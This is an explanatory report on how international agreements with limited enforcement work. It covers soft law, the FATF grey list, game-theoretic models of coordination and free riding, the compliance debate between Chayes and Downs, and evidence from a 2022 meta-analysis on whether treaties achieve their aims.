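# International Cooperation with Limited Enforcement: How It Works, What It Means for Democratic Freedoms, and Whether It Could Support a Global Technology Assessment Body

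## What limited enforcement means and which problems it has to solve

States handle many cross-border problems, such as pollution, epidemics, money laundering and the risks of new technologies, mostly through arrangements that cannot force anyone to comply. A government may sign a code, announce a target and let other governments review its progress, or join a group that can later expel it. An authority able to make every state obey would need a great deal of power, which it might use against people's freedoms. Whether states can solve shared problems without such an authority depends a good deal on the problem, because some agreements need almost no enforcement and others tend to fail without it.

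Enforcement means penalising a state for breaking a commitment, for example through sanctions, expulsion or the withdrawal of a benefit. Compliance means behaving as a commitment requires, for whatever reason, so a state that would have done the same thing anyway still complies. An arrangement has limited enforcement if it cannot coerce states, or can impose only narrow penalties such as the loss of membership or of a benefit.

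### Binding rules and penalties

Political scientists speak of global governance rather than global government. *Global Governance* (Tallberg, Bäckstrand and colleagues, 2023), an assessment of international organisations for the Swedish policy centre SNS, describes a patchwork of bodies and rules with some hierarchy and command but no government in the ordinary sense. Democracy Without Borders says in *Reimagining Global Cooperation* that the word "governance" signals that there is no central authority and little or no capacity to enforce. Every member state has a seat in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are only recommendations unless they concern the UN's own running. The European Union, with its courts and binding law, is the main exception.

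Some rules in this patchwork are legally binding, and others are soft law, meaning written international rules that are not legally binding. Legal scholars sometimes use the term more widely. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) define hard law as precise, binding, and backed by a third party with delegated powers. In their account, an arrangement becomes softer as it loses any of those features, so a vague treaty could count as fairly soft. The discussion below uses the narrower meaning, which is easier to apply. Soft law has become more common. Tallberg and colleagues report that in 13 organisations, including the UN and the major regional bodies, binding acts fell from more than 80 percent of policy output in the 1980s to about 52 percent by the early 2000s, and the share then stayed at that level. They read this mainly as a sign of institutional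 weakness, though they allow that voluntary rules probably attract more participants.

A rule can be legally binding without a penalty for breaking it. When the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change appeared, the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter wrote that treaties must contain enforceable rules with sanctions, and concluded that Paris was essentially a statement of good intentions. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, replies that this treats separate questions as one. A rule is legally binding if it came from a recognised law-making process and officials treat it as an obligation, whether or not a court can apply it or anyone will punish a breach. By that test, Paris is a treaty that creates legal obligations, even though it has no enforcement machinery. Many if not most other international agreements also provide little enforcement.

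Governments nevertheless cared about the legal wording. The last issue negotiators settled in Paris was an error in the text, where "shall" had replaced "should", which turned an intended recommendation into an obligation. Bodansky does not think anyone can say definitively how much it matters whether terms are legally binding. Binding terms may signal a more serious commitment, but they may also lead states to stay out or promise less.

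Countries can also be penalised under rules that are not legally binding. Under a US law called the Pelly Amendment, the government may impose trade sanctions on a country that weakens an international conservation programme, whether or not that country has broken any legal rule. A larger example is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 and which writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", but FATF members commit themselves to carry out the standards in full and to undergo peer reviews, which the FATF publishes. The FATF puts countries that have serious gaps and agree to fix them on a public list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list.

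Grey-listing can be expensive for a country even though it formally restricts no transactions. The large international banks that move money between countries see a listed country as a risk, so they cut credit lines or screen payments more heavily. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) compares listed countries' financial flows with what statistical models would have predicted without the listing, and estimates that banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country producing $50 billion a quarter, that is roughly $650 million to $1.3 billion. The paper also looks for a sudden change at the date of publication, and estimates a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. When countries came off the list, only 40 to 70 percent of the loss was recovered.

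Earlier research was less clear. One study of 38 tax havens found little systematic effect, and another with annual data for 126 countries found no consistent one. Lagarda and Verastegui plausibly attribute this partly to coarse data and to banks adjusting before the formal announcement. An earlier study that used monthly data on payment messages found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. The size of the penalty is therefore debatable, but a non-binding standard can clearly lead to one. These estimates do not measure whether the penalty reduces money laundering.

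A United Nations paper on non-legally binding international agreements points out that such agreements can also produce legal effects, and that international law can still apply to them in some respects.

### A scale of enforcement

Since bindingness is a poor guide to pressure, it is more useful to sort arrangements by what happens to a state that falls short.

| Step | What a state that falls short can expect | Example |
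|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Questions from other governments | The G20, where large economies coordinate financial policy in crises |
| Code | A written standard against which others can measure it | The FATF's recommendations on money laundering |
| Pledge and review | Scrutiny of the target it set for itself and of its results | National climate targets under the Paris Agreement |
| Public criticism | Damage to its reputation, abroad or at home | The FATF grey list |
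| Conditional membership | Loss of its seat, or of a benefit reserved for members | Russia's expulsion from the Council of Europe |
| Economic sanctions | Restrictions on its trade or finance by other governments | FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea |
| Coercion | Physical force | Military action in Korea with Security Council authority, 1950 |

Limited enforcement covers the steps from dialogue to conditional membership. Broad economic sanctions and coercion fall outside it, and this report uses them for comparison. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A group that keeps its own market closed to outsiders who ignore its standard is withholding a benefit, which is still limited enforcement. If the group also tries to cut those outsiders off from everyone else's market, it is using sanctions.

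The FATF appears three times in the table because a single body can work at several steps. It puts countries with the worst failings on a second list, the black list. FATF (2025) calls on all governments to have banks check transactions with these countries more closely and, in the most serious cases, to apply countermeasures. According to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), in October 2026 the FATF was still calling for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on Burma. The FATF cannot carry out these measures itself and depends on governments and banks to act on what it publishes.

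Expulsion and suspension are fairly rare. Tallberg and colleagues cite a count of 95 suspensions between 1980 and 2010 in a sample of 308 organisations. The Council of Europe expelled Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, and Russia was still suspended from the FATF in June 2026 (FATF 2026, *Outcomes FATF Plenary, 17-19 June 2026*). Collective force is rarer still. In 1950 the Security Council authorised military help for South Korea against the North's attack while the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the decision, was boycotting the Council. Democracy Without Borders calls these circumstances exceptional.

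The steps use different kinds of pressure, and a higher step does not always apply more of it. Being on the grey list can reduce a country's inflows by more than 1% of quarterly GDP. Losing a seat in the World Tourism Organization, as Russia also did, is a higher step but presumably costs much less.

### Coordination problems and free riding

How much pressure an agreement needs depends on what each state would gain by breaking it. In the 1980s, political scientists used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to separate two situations. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, asked why self-interested states with no authority above them would prefer to decide jointly. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticized his colleagues for treating one game, the prisoners' dilemma, as if it represented all problems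 of cooperation.

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party wants to do what the others do. Suppose countries A and B must each choose a technical standard for their telephone networks. A's firms already use standard X and B's firms use standard Y, so each country prefers its own. But if they choose differently, calls between them do not connect and neither benefits. In each cell of the table, the first number is A's benefit and the second is B's.

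| | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A adopts Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose the countries agree on X. Country B would prefer Y, but if it breaks the agreement and switches, its benefit falls from 2 to 0. Country A's would fall from 3 to 0. Neither has any reason to cheat, even in secret, so the agreement enforces itself without monitoring or threats. The countries still have to bargain beforehand over whose standard to adopt, which can be slow and bitter because the winner gets the extra unit of benefit for as long as the standard lasts. A forum for negotiation and a clear written text help with this bargaining, while penalties for breaking the agreement add almost nothing.

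Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving its cost to others. Suppose two countries, A and B, share polluted air. Cutting emissions costs a country 3 and gives each of the two a benefit of 2 from cleaner air. If both cut, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only A cuts, A ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, while B gains 2 at no cost.

| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
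| **A does not cut** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cuts, A gets 1 by cutting and 2 by not cutting. If B does not cut, A gets −1 by cutting and 0 by not cutting. A does better by not cutting in either case, and the same is true for B. So neither cuts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both cut. This is the prisoners' dilemma. A promise to cut does not change the payoffs, so each country still has a reason to break it after signing.

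A penalty for failing to cut changes a country's incentives. A cut costs the country that makes it 3 and brings that country a benefit of 2, so a penalty greater than 1 makes cutting the better choice whatever the other side does. In general, if a cut costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *N* countries, the group gains from it whenever *Nb* is greater than *c*, but a country acting for itself will make the cut only if *b* alone is greater than *c*. Free riding is a problem when *c* is between *b* and *Nb*. With ten countries and the same numbers, each cut costs 3 and produces 20 in total benefits, but every country still prefers to leave cutting to the other nine.

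However, somebody has to impose the penalty. Refusing to trade with a polluter also hurts the country that refuses, so each country would rather leave the punishment to others, even though they all benefit from it. States can also escape a penalty by never joining the agreement. Democracy Without Borders observes that governments choose which treaties to enter and may withdraw from them, so negotiators usually work by consensus, and a few reluctant governments can delay or weaken an agreement.

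Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation*, used simple models of this sort to compare how treaties can work. He concludes that states generally struggle both to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce their agreements, but find it relatively easy to coordinate. How much this helps depends on how many problems are coordination problems. According to Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, theorists of the 1980s granted that states could agree on telecommunications standards without much trouble, but considered the prisoners' dilemma more common and more fundamental in world politics.

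In both tables, countries choose only once, and the tables leave out the voters and reputations that real governments have to consider. Real governments also meet repeatedly. Scholars dispute how far these pressures can replace a penalty. Some problems fit neither table. Democracy Without Borders uses the term "weakest-link problem" for cases where one inadequate participant can spoil everyone's effort, as when a single country fails to detect a disease outbreak. If that country lacks laboratories, money or training would help more than a fine.

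### Democratic freedoms and technology assessment

Democratic freedoms have two parts. Civil liberties, such as freedom of speech, privacy and a fair trial, protect people from those in power. Self-government is citizens' power to choose and remove those who make their laws. An international body could damage either one without the other. Inspectors with a right to read private messages would threaten civil liberties even if every country's voters had approved the scheme. A standard that affected nobody's speech or privacy might still weaken self-government if a country had to adopt it without having had a say in it. When the FATF put Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq on the grey list in June 2026, neither was a member, and only members sit in the plenary meeting that makes such decisions. A body with no legal power over a country can therefore still press it to change its laws. This leaves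 open whether weakness at the international level protects freedom at home, a separate question from the older argument over world government and liberty.

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects and of the policy options, done to inform public decisions. An assessment of a new kind of AI system, for example, might cover what the system can do, who could be harmed and what governments could do about it, while leaving the choice to them. At the international level, this work usually falls to a scientific panel, a group of experts that reviews evidence for governments without deciding policy. The main current example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. An assessment body faces both of the problems above, and so may need enforcement even though it only gives advice.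 Agreeing on common definitions and test methods is largely a coordination problem. Paying for the studies invites free riding because every government can read the results. Sharing information about a country's own laboratories and companies does too, because it disadvantages the country that discloses it and mostly benefits everyone else.

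## Why states comply without being forced, and how demanding an agreement can be

In the polluted-air game, each country would break a promise to cut emissions unless somebody penalised it. Real governments, however, seem to keep most of their treaties, although few treaties carry a penalty. In the 1990s, two groups of American scholars disagreed about why. One group thought penalties had little to do with compliance. The other replied that governments keep their treaties because they rarely sign ones that are hard to keep.

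### Why breaches happen

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally intend to keep their agreements. They call this an assumption because they do not think anyone could prove it by counting cases of compliance and violation. They see no obvious way, for example, to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey and Jordan against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The rival claim, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is just as hard to test.

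Chayes and Chayes give three reasons for expecting compliance. First, no government has the staff to keep reweighing the pros and cons of every treaty, so officials normally follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes an outright breach has a lot of persuading to do. Second, governments choose which treaties to join and spend years shaping the text. Before the talks on the 1985 ozone convention, the US State Department cleared its position with nine other government bodies, including the space agency and the budget office. After this much preparation, a government has usually made sure it can accept the result. Third, officials tend to regard a treaty as an obligation. Chayes and Chayes doubt that foreign ministries would argue so long over wording if they expected nobody to feel bound by it.

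If states mean to comply, breaches must have some other cause, such as unclear language. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty of the postwar decades, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese steel, the Nixon administration imposed no quota, but Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their sales. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that broke the rule.

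Some states also fail to comply because they lack the capacity. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, requires its members to report how much of these chemicals they use. Four years after the signing, only about half had reported in full. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures.

Compliance can also take time. A promise to cut emissions binds a government, but power companies and drivers produce the emissions, and changing what they do can take years of new laws and investment. Circumstances may change in the meantime. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states inherited a commitment to destroy nuclear weapons, and many of them may not have had the knowledge or money to do it.

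Punishment would not help much with any of these problems. Chayes and Chayes instead recommend procedures for settling what an unclear text means, technical and financial help for states that cannot comply, and transparency so that governments can see what the others are doing. They think sanctions cost too much and are too hard to organise for routine use, and they put more faith in persistent questioning. A government that appears to be in breach has to give reasons, other governments answer each one, and eventually the government must either comply or openly defy a rule it has accepted.

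They do not expect perfect compliance. American police mostly ignore drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit, and a treaty can likewise survive a fair number of breaches if the basic bargain holds. One of their examples is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which let the United States and the Soviet Union build early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres inside the country, and said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar. This is weaker evidence for persuasion than it looks, because the United States had also made progress on new arms agreements conditional on a solution, so the Soviet Union stood to lose something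 if it held out.

### The selection problem

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but deny that this makes penalties unimportant. They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who supported cuts to music budgets wants to know whether the cuts did any harm, so she counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and in a rival district that kept its funding. Both sets of orchestras make very few, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that can hardly rehearse will choose easier music, perhaps Haydn instead of Mahler. Unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces, she can learn almost nothing about the value of rehearsals by counting mistakes.

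Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect states to keep breaking. A high compliance rate could therefore mean that states will keep any agreement without enforcement, or only that they sign agreements that need none. This is a selection problem, because the treaties that exist are not a random sample of the treaties that states could have made.

Downs and colleagues judge how demanding an agreement is by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that requires a 30 percent cut in emissions is deep if its members' emissions would otherwise have risen. It is shallow if they would have cut by 28 percent anyway, even if all of them comply. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it roughly from the situation at the time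 of signing or the trend before it.

By this standard, several famous agreements were shallow. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based missile launchers, but the United States was building none and the agreement let the Soviet Union finish those it had started. The follow-up treaty, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

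Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, found much the same in environmental law. Hardly any of the more than 140 multilateral environmental agreements provided for tough penalties, yet compliance was high wherever researchers had measured it. In 1985 a group of European countries agreed to cut sulphur emissions to 30 percent below their 1980 level within eight years. Several met the target almost as soon as they signed, because they were already working to reduce air pollution in their cities. A country can comply with the Ramsar Convention on wetlands by listing a single site and making a minimal effort to protect it.

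Downs and colleagues also dispute the idea that most breaches are innocent. The Washington naval treaty of the 1920s let its members convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The two American conversions came closer to 36,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Unclear wording or a lack of expertise can hardly explain these breaches. In eleven international fisheries commissions, the rich countries that broke the rules could have monitored their own catches, but they saw little point in restraining their fishermen while other countries' boats ignored the limits.

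If deeper agreements need more enforcement, the two should appear together. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) found a correlation of 0.74 between them in a set of multilateral environmental agreements, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Trade agreements show the same pattern. Under GATT, a government could block a ruling against it. When members took on more demanding commitments in the 1990s and created the World Trade Organization, they also agreed that rulings would stand unless every member voted to reject them. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show that enforcement made the deeper commitments possible. Governments might include both deeper commitments and stronger enforcement in the agreements they care most about.

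The superpowers' arms agreements around the end of the Cold War are also awkward exceptions. The two sides agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles in Europe and to cut their strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with no provision for penalties. Downs and colleagues admit that these agreements look deep, but add that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. This is a fair point, but it also shows how much the argument depends on a counterfactual that nobody can measure directly. Studies that compare results with and without a treaty, including a meta-analysis discussed in the next section, provide better evidence on this question than compliance rates.

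### Self-enforcing agreements

A deep agreement may need a penalty, but a world authority does not have to impose it. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010) defines a self-enforcing agreement as one that the parties keep as long as each gains more from continuing it than from ending it. Each party can punish the other by ending the cooperation they both value.

Suppose two countries agree to lower their tariffs. In each period, a country gets *C* if both comply. If it cheats while the other complies, it gets *D*, which is larger. If they stop cooperating, each gets *N*, which is smaller than *C*. A country that cheats gains *D* − *C* once. The other country then suspends the agreement for *n* periods, which costs the cheater *C* − *N* each time. Because governments care less about later losses, the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each loss according to how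 far away it is. A country will comply if

*D* − *C* ≤ *d*(*C* − *N*) + *d*²(*C* − *N*) + … + *d*ⁿ(*C* − *N*).

The left side is what the state gains by cheating, and the right side is what it loses during the suspension. If *C* = 10, *D* = 16, *N* = 8 and *d* = 0.95, the state gains 6 by cheating and loses 2 in each period of suspension, before discounting.

| Periods of suspended cooperation | Loss in the last period, discounted | Total loss |
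|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 3.71 |
| 3 | 1.71 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 7.05 |

Three periods of suspension are not enough to deter cheating, because the loss of 5.42 is smaller than the gain of 6, but four are enough. If *D* rises to 60 and nothing else changes, the gain from cheating becomes 50. Each extra period of suspension adds a little less to the loss than the one before, so even a permanent suspension would cost the cheater only 2 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 38, and no length of suspension would be enough to sustain the agreement.

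Whether a government complies depends on its patience as well as its temptation to cheat. With *D* back at 16, the threat of an endless suspension deters cheating only if *d*, the weight the government gives to the next period, is at least 0.75. If *d* is lower, the government will cheat whatever the other side threatens.

Downs and colleagues ran this kind of calculation for tariffs. In their model, both countries charge 100 percent when they have no treaty, and the discount factor is again 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. The deepest cut the countries can sustain, even if each threatens to abandon the treaty forever, is 37.19 percent. The limit exists because doubling the cut in their equations quadruples the one-off gain from cheating but less than doubles the gain from mutual compliance. The exact figure depends on the model's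 assumptions, so it can't be used to estimate how far real tariffs can fall. The  general finding that a deeper agreement needs a larger penalty does apply to other cases.

Neither country needs a court or a police force for this, because each can raise its own tariffs again if the other cheats. Once one has done so, the other has no reason to keep its tariffs low. Governments can also punish cheating in other ways, and Downs's examples include withholding a promised loan and excluding the offender from another joint project. Downs disagrees with Chayes and Chayes partly because he defines enforcement so broadly. Alter observes in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* that lawyers tend to think of enforcement as the formal mechanisms in a treaty, while Downs counts anything that makes cheating less attractive. By Downs's definition, the American pressure over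 the Krasnoyarsk radar was enforcement.

The table assumes that the other side always notices cheating. If it notices only half the time, a cheater can expect to lose only half as much, and the suspension has to last eight periods instead of four to deter it. Better monitoring can therefore replace some punishment. Clear wording also helps, because a government that mistakes an honest dispute for cheating may suspend a useful agreement for no reason.

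Withdrawn reciprocity works best when two countries exchange something that each can withhold. It works badly for shared goods such as clean air. If one of ten countries keeps polluting, the other nine cannot take the cleaner air away from it, and if they start polluting again, they also hurt one another. Downs notes that each country also has less reason to punish a violator as the number of members grows. He thinks it is still believable that governments might respond more mildly, by policing their own industries less strictly if a competitor kept breaking the rules. Otherwise, the members have to link the agreement to something they can withhold, such as trade or aid.

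### Reputation

When a government breaks a promise, others may also become less willing to make agreements with it. Guzman (2008), in *Reputation and International Law*, argues that states value a reputation for compliance because it makes their promises believable, which lets them cooperate without coercion. Losing that reputation could serve as a penalty where reciprocity fails. In the example where a country gains 50 by cheating and loses 38 from endless suspension, a loss of reputation worth 12 or more would be enough to make it comply. Other countries also lose nothing by trusting a violator less, whereas refusing to trade with it hurts them too.

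The size of the loss depends on how far the distrust spreads. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, compare a state to a teenager hired to build a website who turns out to know little about programming. A stranger might decide he is unreliable and cancel plans to have him look after the house. Someone who has known him for years and seen him do other jobs well will only stop asking him to program. States also know a good deal about one another, and Downs and Jones argue that a breach should lower trust only in agreements that are burdensome for similar reasons and that matter no more to the violator than the one it broke. A state that neglects a minor environmental treaty may still be a good military ally. This would explain why a state's compliance record often differs considerably from treaty to treaty, which would be odd if every breach damaged a single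 reputation.

Guzman argues that the damage to a state's reputation is strongest in areas close to the breach and weaker further away. In *The limits of reputation on compliance*, Brewster (2009) doubts even that. If voters elect a Green party, other governments may expect the country to keep its environmental treaties better and its trade commitments worse. She also points out that a breach harms the state's reputation, but the government that chooses to commit it may soon be out of office. In the worked example, a government that expects to leave office after three more periods would weigh a loss of only 5.42 against a gain of 6, and would cheat. Its successor can tell other countries that the breach was the previous government's policy.

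Brewster thinks reputation is an especially weak incentive to comply on climate change and nuclear weapons, where Guzman had expected it to help. Other countries need as many participants as possible, so they are unlikely to shut a violator out of the next climate agreement. In Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a reviewer of Guzman's book similarly doubted that reciprocity, retaliation or reputation explains compliance with the treaty that created the court. If one member sheltered war criminals, the others would gain nothing by doing the same.

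These effects are hard to measure. Brewster complains that without a way to estimate how much a state loses when its reputation suffers, a theorist can credit reputation with every case of compliance. Simmons reports some direct evidence from surveys by the political scientist Michael Tomz, who found that people were much more likely to oppose a policy when he told them it violated international law. She warns that respondents may not vote in line with their answers.

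In practice, concern for reputation usually combines with other pressures. In 1989 the members of the convention on trade in endangered species banned commercial trade in ivory. Japan could legally have opted out but chose not to, and the head of its Environment Agency said this was "to avoid isolation in the international community". Chayes and Chayes add that the United States had hinted at trade sanctions and that Japan wanted to host the next conference. Since opting out would have been legal, Japan's concern for its reputation was more about its general standing than its record of keeping promises.

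So reputation probably adds a modest amount to the right side of the inequality. It is likely to matter most when a breach is easy to see, the agreement resembles others the state wants, and the state's government expects to stay in power.

### Tankers, ozone and climate

Both sides of the debate cite oil tankers, which used to discharge oily water at sea, as evidence for their view. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge. Inspectors could rarely tell what a captain had done in mid-ocean, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule and required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with the oil. The tanks were expensive, but compliance was almost perfect.

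Chayes and Chayes emphasise that the rule was better because an inspector can see whether a ship has the required tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Alter adds that insurers would not cover ships without the equipment, and that oil companies would not hire uninsured ships. It seems unlikely that either the rule or these penalties would have worked alone. Ports could not have detained ships for discharges that nobody saw, and owners would have had little reason to pay for the tanks if they could do business without them.

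The Montreal Protocol is a harder test because some of its members failed to comply. By late 1994 it was clear that Russia, Belarus and Ukraine would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production and use of the worst ozone-destroying chemicals. According to Victor, the cause was the collapse of the Soviet Union rather than a plan to break the treaty. The new governments could not control their factories or pay for the change. The treaty's implementation committee tried the managerial approach of requests and discussion, but Russia would not even supply data. Then the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, offered to pay much of the cost if Russia went through the committee's review. Western governments also signalled informally that trade sanctions were possible. Russia then supplied the data and eventually a plan that others could check.

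Chayes and Chayes were right about the cause of this breach, but their remedies ended it only when backed by money and a threat. Victor thinks there is too little evidence to settle the debate and that both sides deserve some support. Most agreements are shallow, so most breaches are accidents or misjudgements, and help and clarification are sensible responses. Coordination agreements also need little more than that. But this does not show that demanding agreements would do as well without penalties. On that question Downs and colleagues have the better argument, provided that "penalty" includes withdrawn benefits and that the agreement gives states a real reason to cheat.

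Downs and colleagues go too far if they mean that a deep agreement always needs pressure from other states. Every advanced industrial country met its obligation under the Montreal Protocol to phase out the worst ozone-destroying chemicals. Victor attributes this to pressure at home, where voters worried about skin cancer, campaign groups watched governments, and courts could hold officials to their own laws. Downs and colleagues doubt that the protocol was deep, citing economists who thought it largely formalized cuts that firms were ready to make anyway. Victor does not believe that rich countries would have banned the chemicals so quickly without the protocol. Poorer countries had less pressure at home, and most of them joined because a fund of nearly $1 billion covered their extra costs.

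Victor worried most that diplomats would copy the ozone treaty when they dealt with climate change. They had got used to agreeing on targets first and leaving enforcement for later, and the good compliance record seemed to justify the habit. But that record came from cheap commitments, domestic pressure in rich democracies, and compensation that donors could afford. All three are in much shorter supply for climate change. Deep cuts could be costly, and a growing share of emissions comes from countries that are not rich democracies. A fund like the one for ozone might need tens or hundreds of billions of dollars just to slow warming. Even committed governments would have to keep up the effort for decades, through many elections.

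To make compliance cheaper, he therefore proposed that the rich democracies, which do most of the world's innovation, coordinate their work on clean energy technology and let markets spread the results. If clean energy costs little more than coal, a country gains little by cheating, and a small penalty or none may be enough. Downs and colleagues similarly conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for international cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They did not recommend relying on such changes, because governments know little about how to produce them on purpose. Technology may be the easiest of the three to influence. Members of the Montreal Protocol were able to tighten its limits partly because firms had found substitutes for the restricted chemicals.

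## What treaties and codes without penalties have achieved

To measure a treaty's effect, rather than compliance with it, researchers usually compare countries that joined with countries that did not, or the years before the treaty with the years after. The first systematic attempt to combine such studies was *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, which Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues at York University in Toronto published in 2022.

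### The 2022 review

Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that over ten years the team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Poirier writes in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that only about 82 of them gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of separate studies. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

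Some studies measured child labour and others measured migration or foreign investment, so the team needed a common scale. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the plan they published beforehand, proposed dividing each treaty's effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much that outcome varies between countries. For example, if members of a rights treaty score 8 points higher than other countries on an index with a standard deviation of 20, the effect is 0.4 standard deviations. The effect is the same size if members of a pollution treaty emit 4 kilograms less sulphur per person and the standard deviation is 10. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.4 is between small (0.2) and moderate (0.5). The method assumes that standard deviations differ only because the outcomes have different units. If the countries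 in one study are more alike, the same improvement will look bigger.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that the finished review used Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. If the 8-point difference has a standard error of 4, Z is 2, which is about the level at which researchers call a result statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be due to chance. A study with four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and give a Z of 4 for the same 8 points. Z-statistics are therefore better at showing whether treaties had any effect than how large it was.

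Only trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. CTV News cites NAFTA, the North American free trade agreement, which increased foreign investment and trade between industries. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect in the intended direction. That does not prove these treaties did nothing, since Poirier and Hoffman say many of them either failed or lacked studies rigorous enough to show a benefit.

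A few treaties seemed to do harm. Countries that ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights records afterwards, no better health outcomes, and more child labour. By contrast, GATT, the postwar trade treaty, had one of the largest beneficial effects on child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments join rights treaties for the diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for ignoring them. This could explain why a treaty has no effect, but it does not fully explain why conditions would get worse. Closer monitoring after ratification might also reveal existing abuses and lower a country's rating.

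Studies that record only whether a country ratified a rights treaty may also miss some of the good these treaties do. The Wilson Quarterly's *Not Just Window Dressing* reports on the sociologist Wade Cole, who studied four UN rights treaties in 148 countries. He measured each government's commitment by whether it had ratified or only signed, whether it had attached reservations, and whether it had promised extra monitoring and enforcement. Cole argues that the treaties are more effective than some critics think. But a government that accepts extra monitoring probably meant to behave well anyway, so his conclusion is open to the selection problem too.

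### The evidence on enforcement

Hoffman's team also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties with enforcement did better. The team counted a treaty as having enforcement if a court, committee or other legal authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties in these fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

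*Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* cites this conclusion as a reason to doubt health treaties without enforcement, although health was not one of the review's six fields. The commentary still calls a vaccine treaty essential. But the finding rests on very few treaties, as the figures in CTV News show.

| Field | Treaties in the analysis | Treaties with enforcement |
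|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 |

All the evidence for enforcement outside trade and finance therefore comes from two environmental treaties. Anything else unusual about those two, such as the wealth of their members or the cost of what they required, could explain their better results. The comparison is more even in trade and finance, where nine treaties have enforcement and eleven do not. Poirier says that enforcement made no difference there and that both kinds of treaty worked.

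Governments also decide which treaties get penalties. They may accept penalties only where they already expect to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. Or they may save penalties for problems where the temptation to cheat is strongest, which would make it look less effective. The review cannot show which of these happened, or how many countries would stay out of an existing treaty if someone added a penalty.

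Treaties negotiated by small groups seemed to do better than those from large forums. Poirier, who mentions groups of fewer than about five countries, suggests that their members may be more like-minded or feel more accountable to one another. Large forums may also produce weaker treaties because they need consensus. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. But this difference may largely repeat the finding about trade, since economic organisations mostly write economic treaties.

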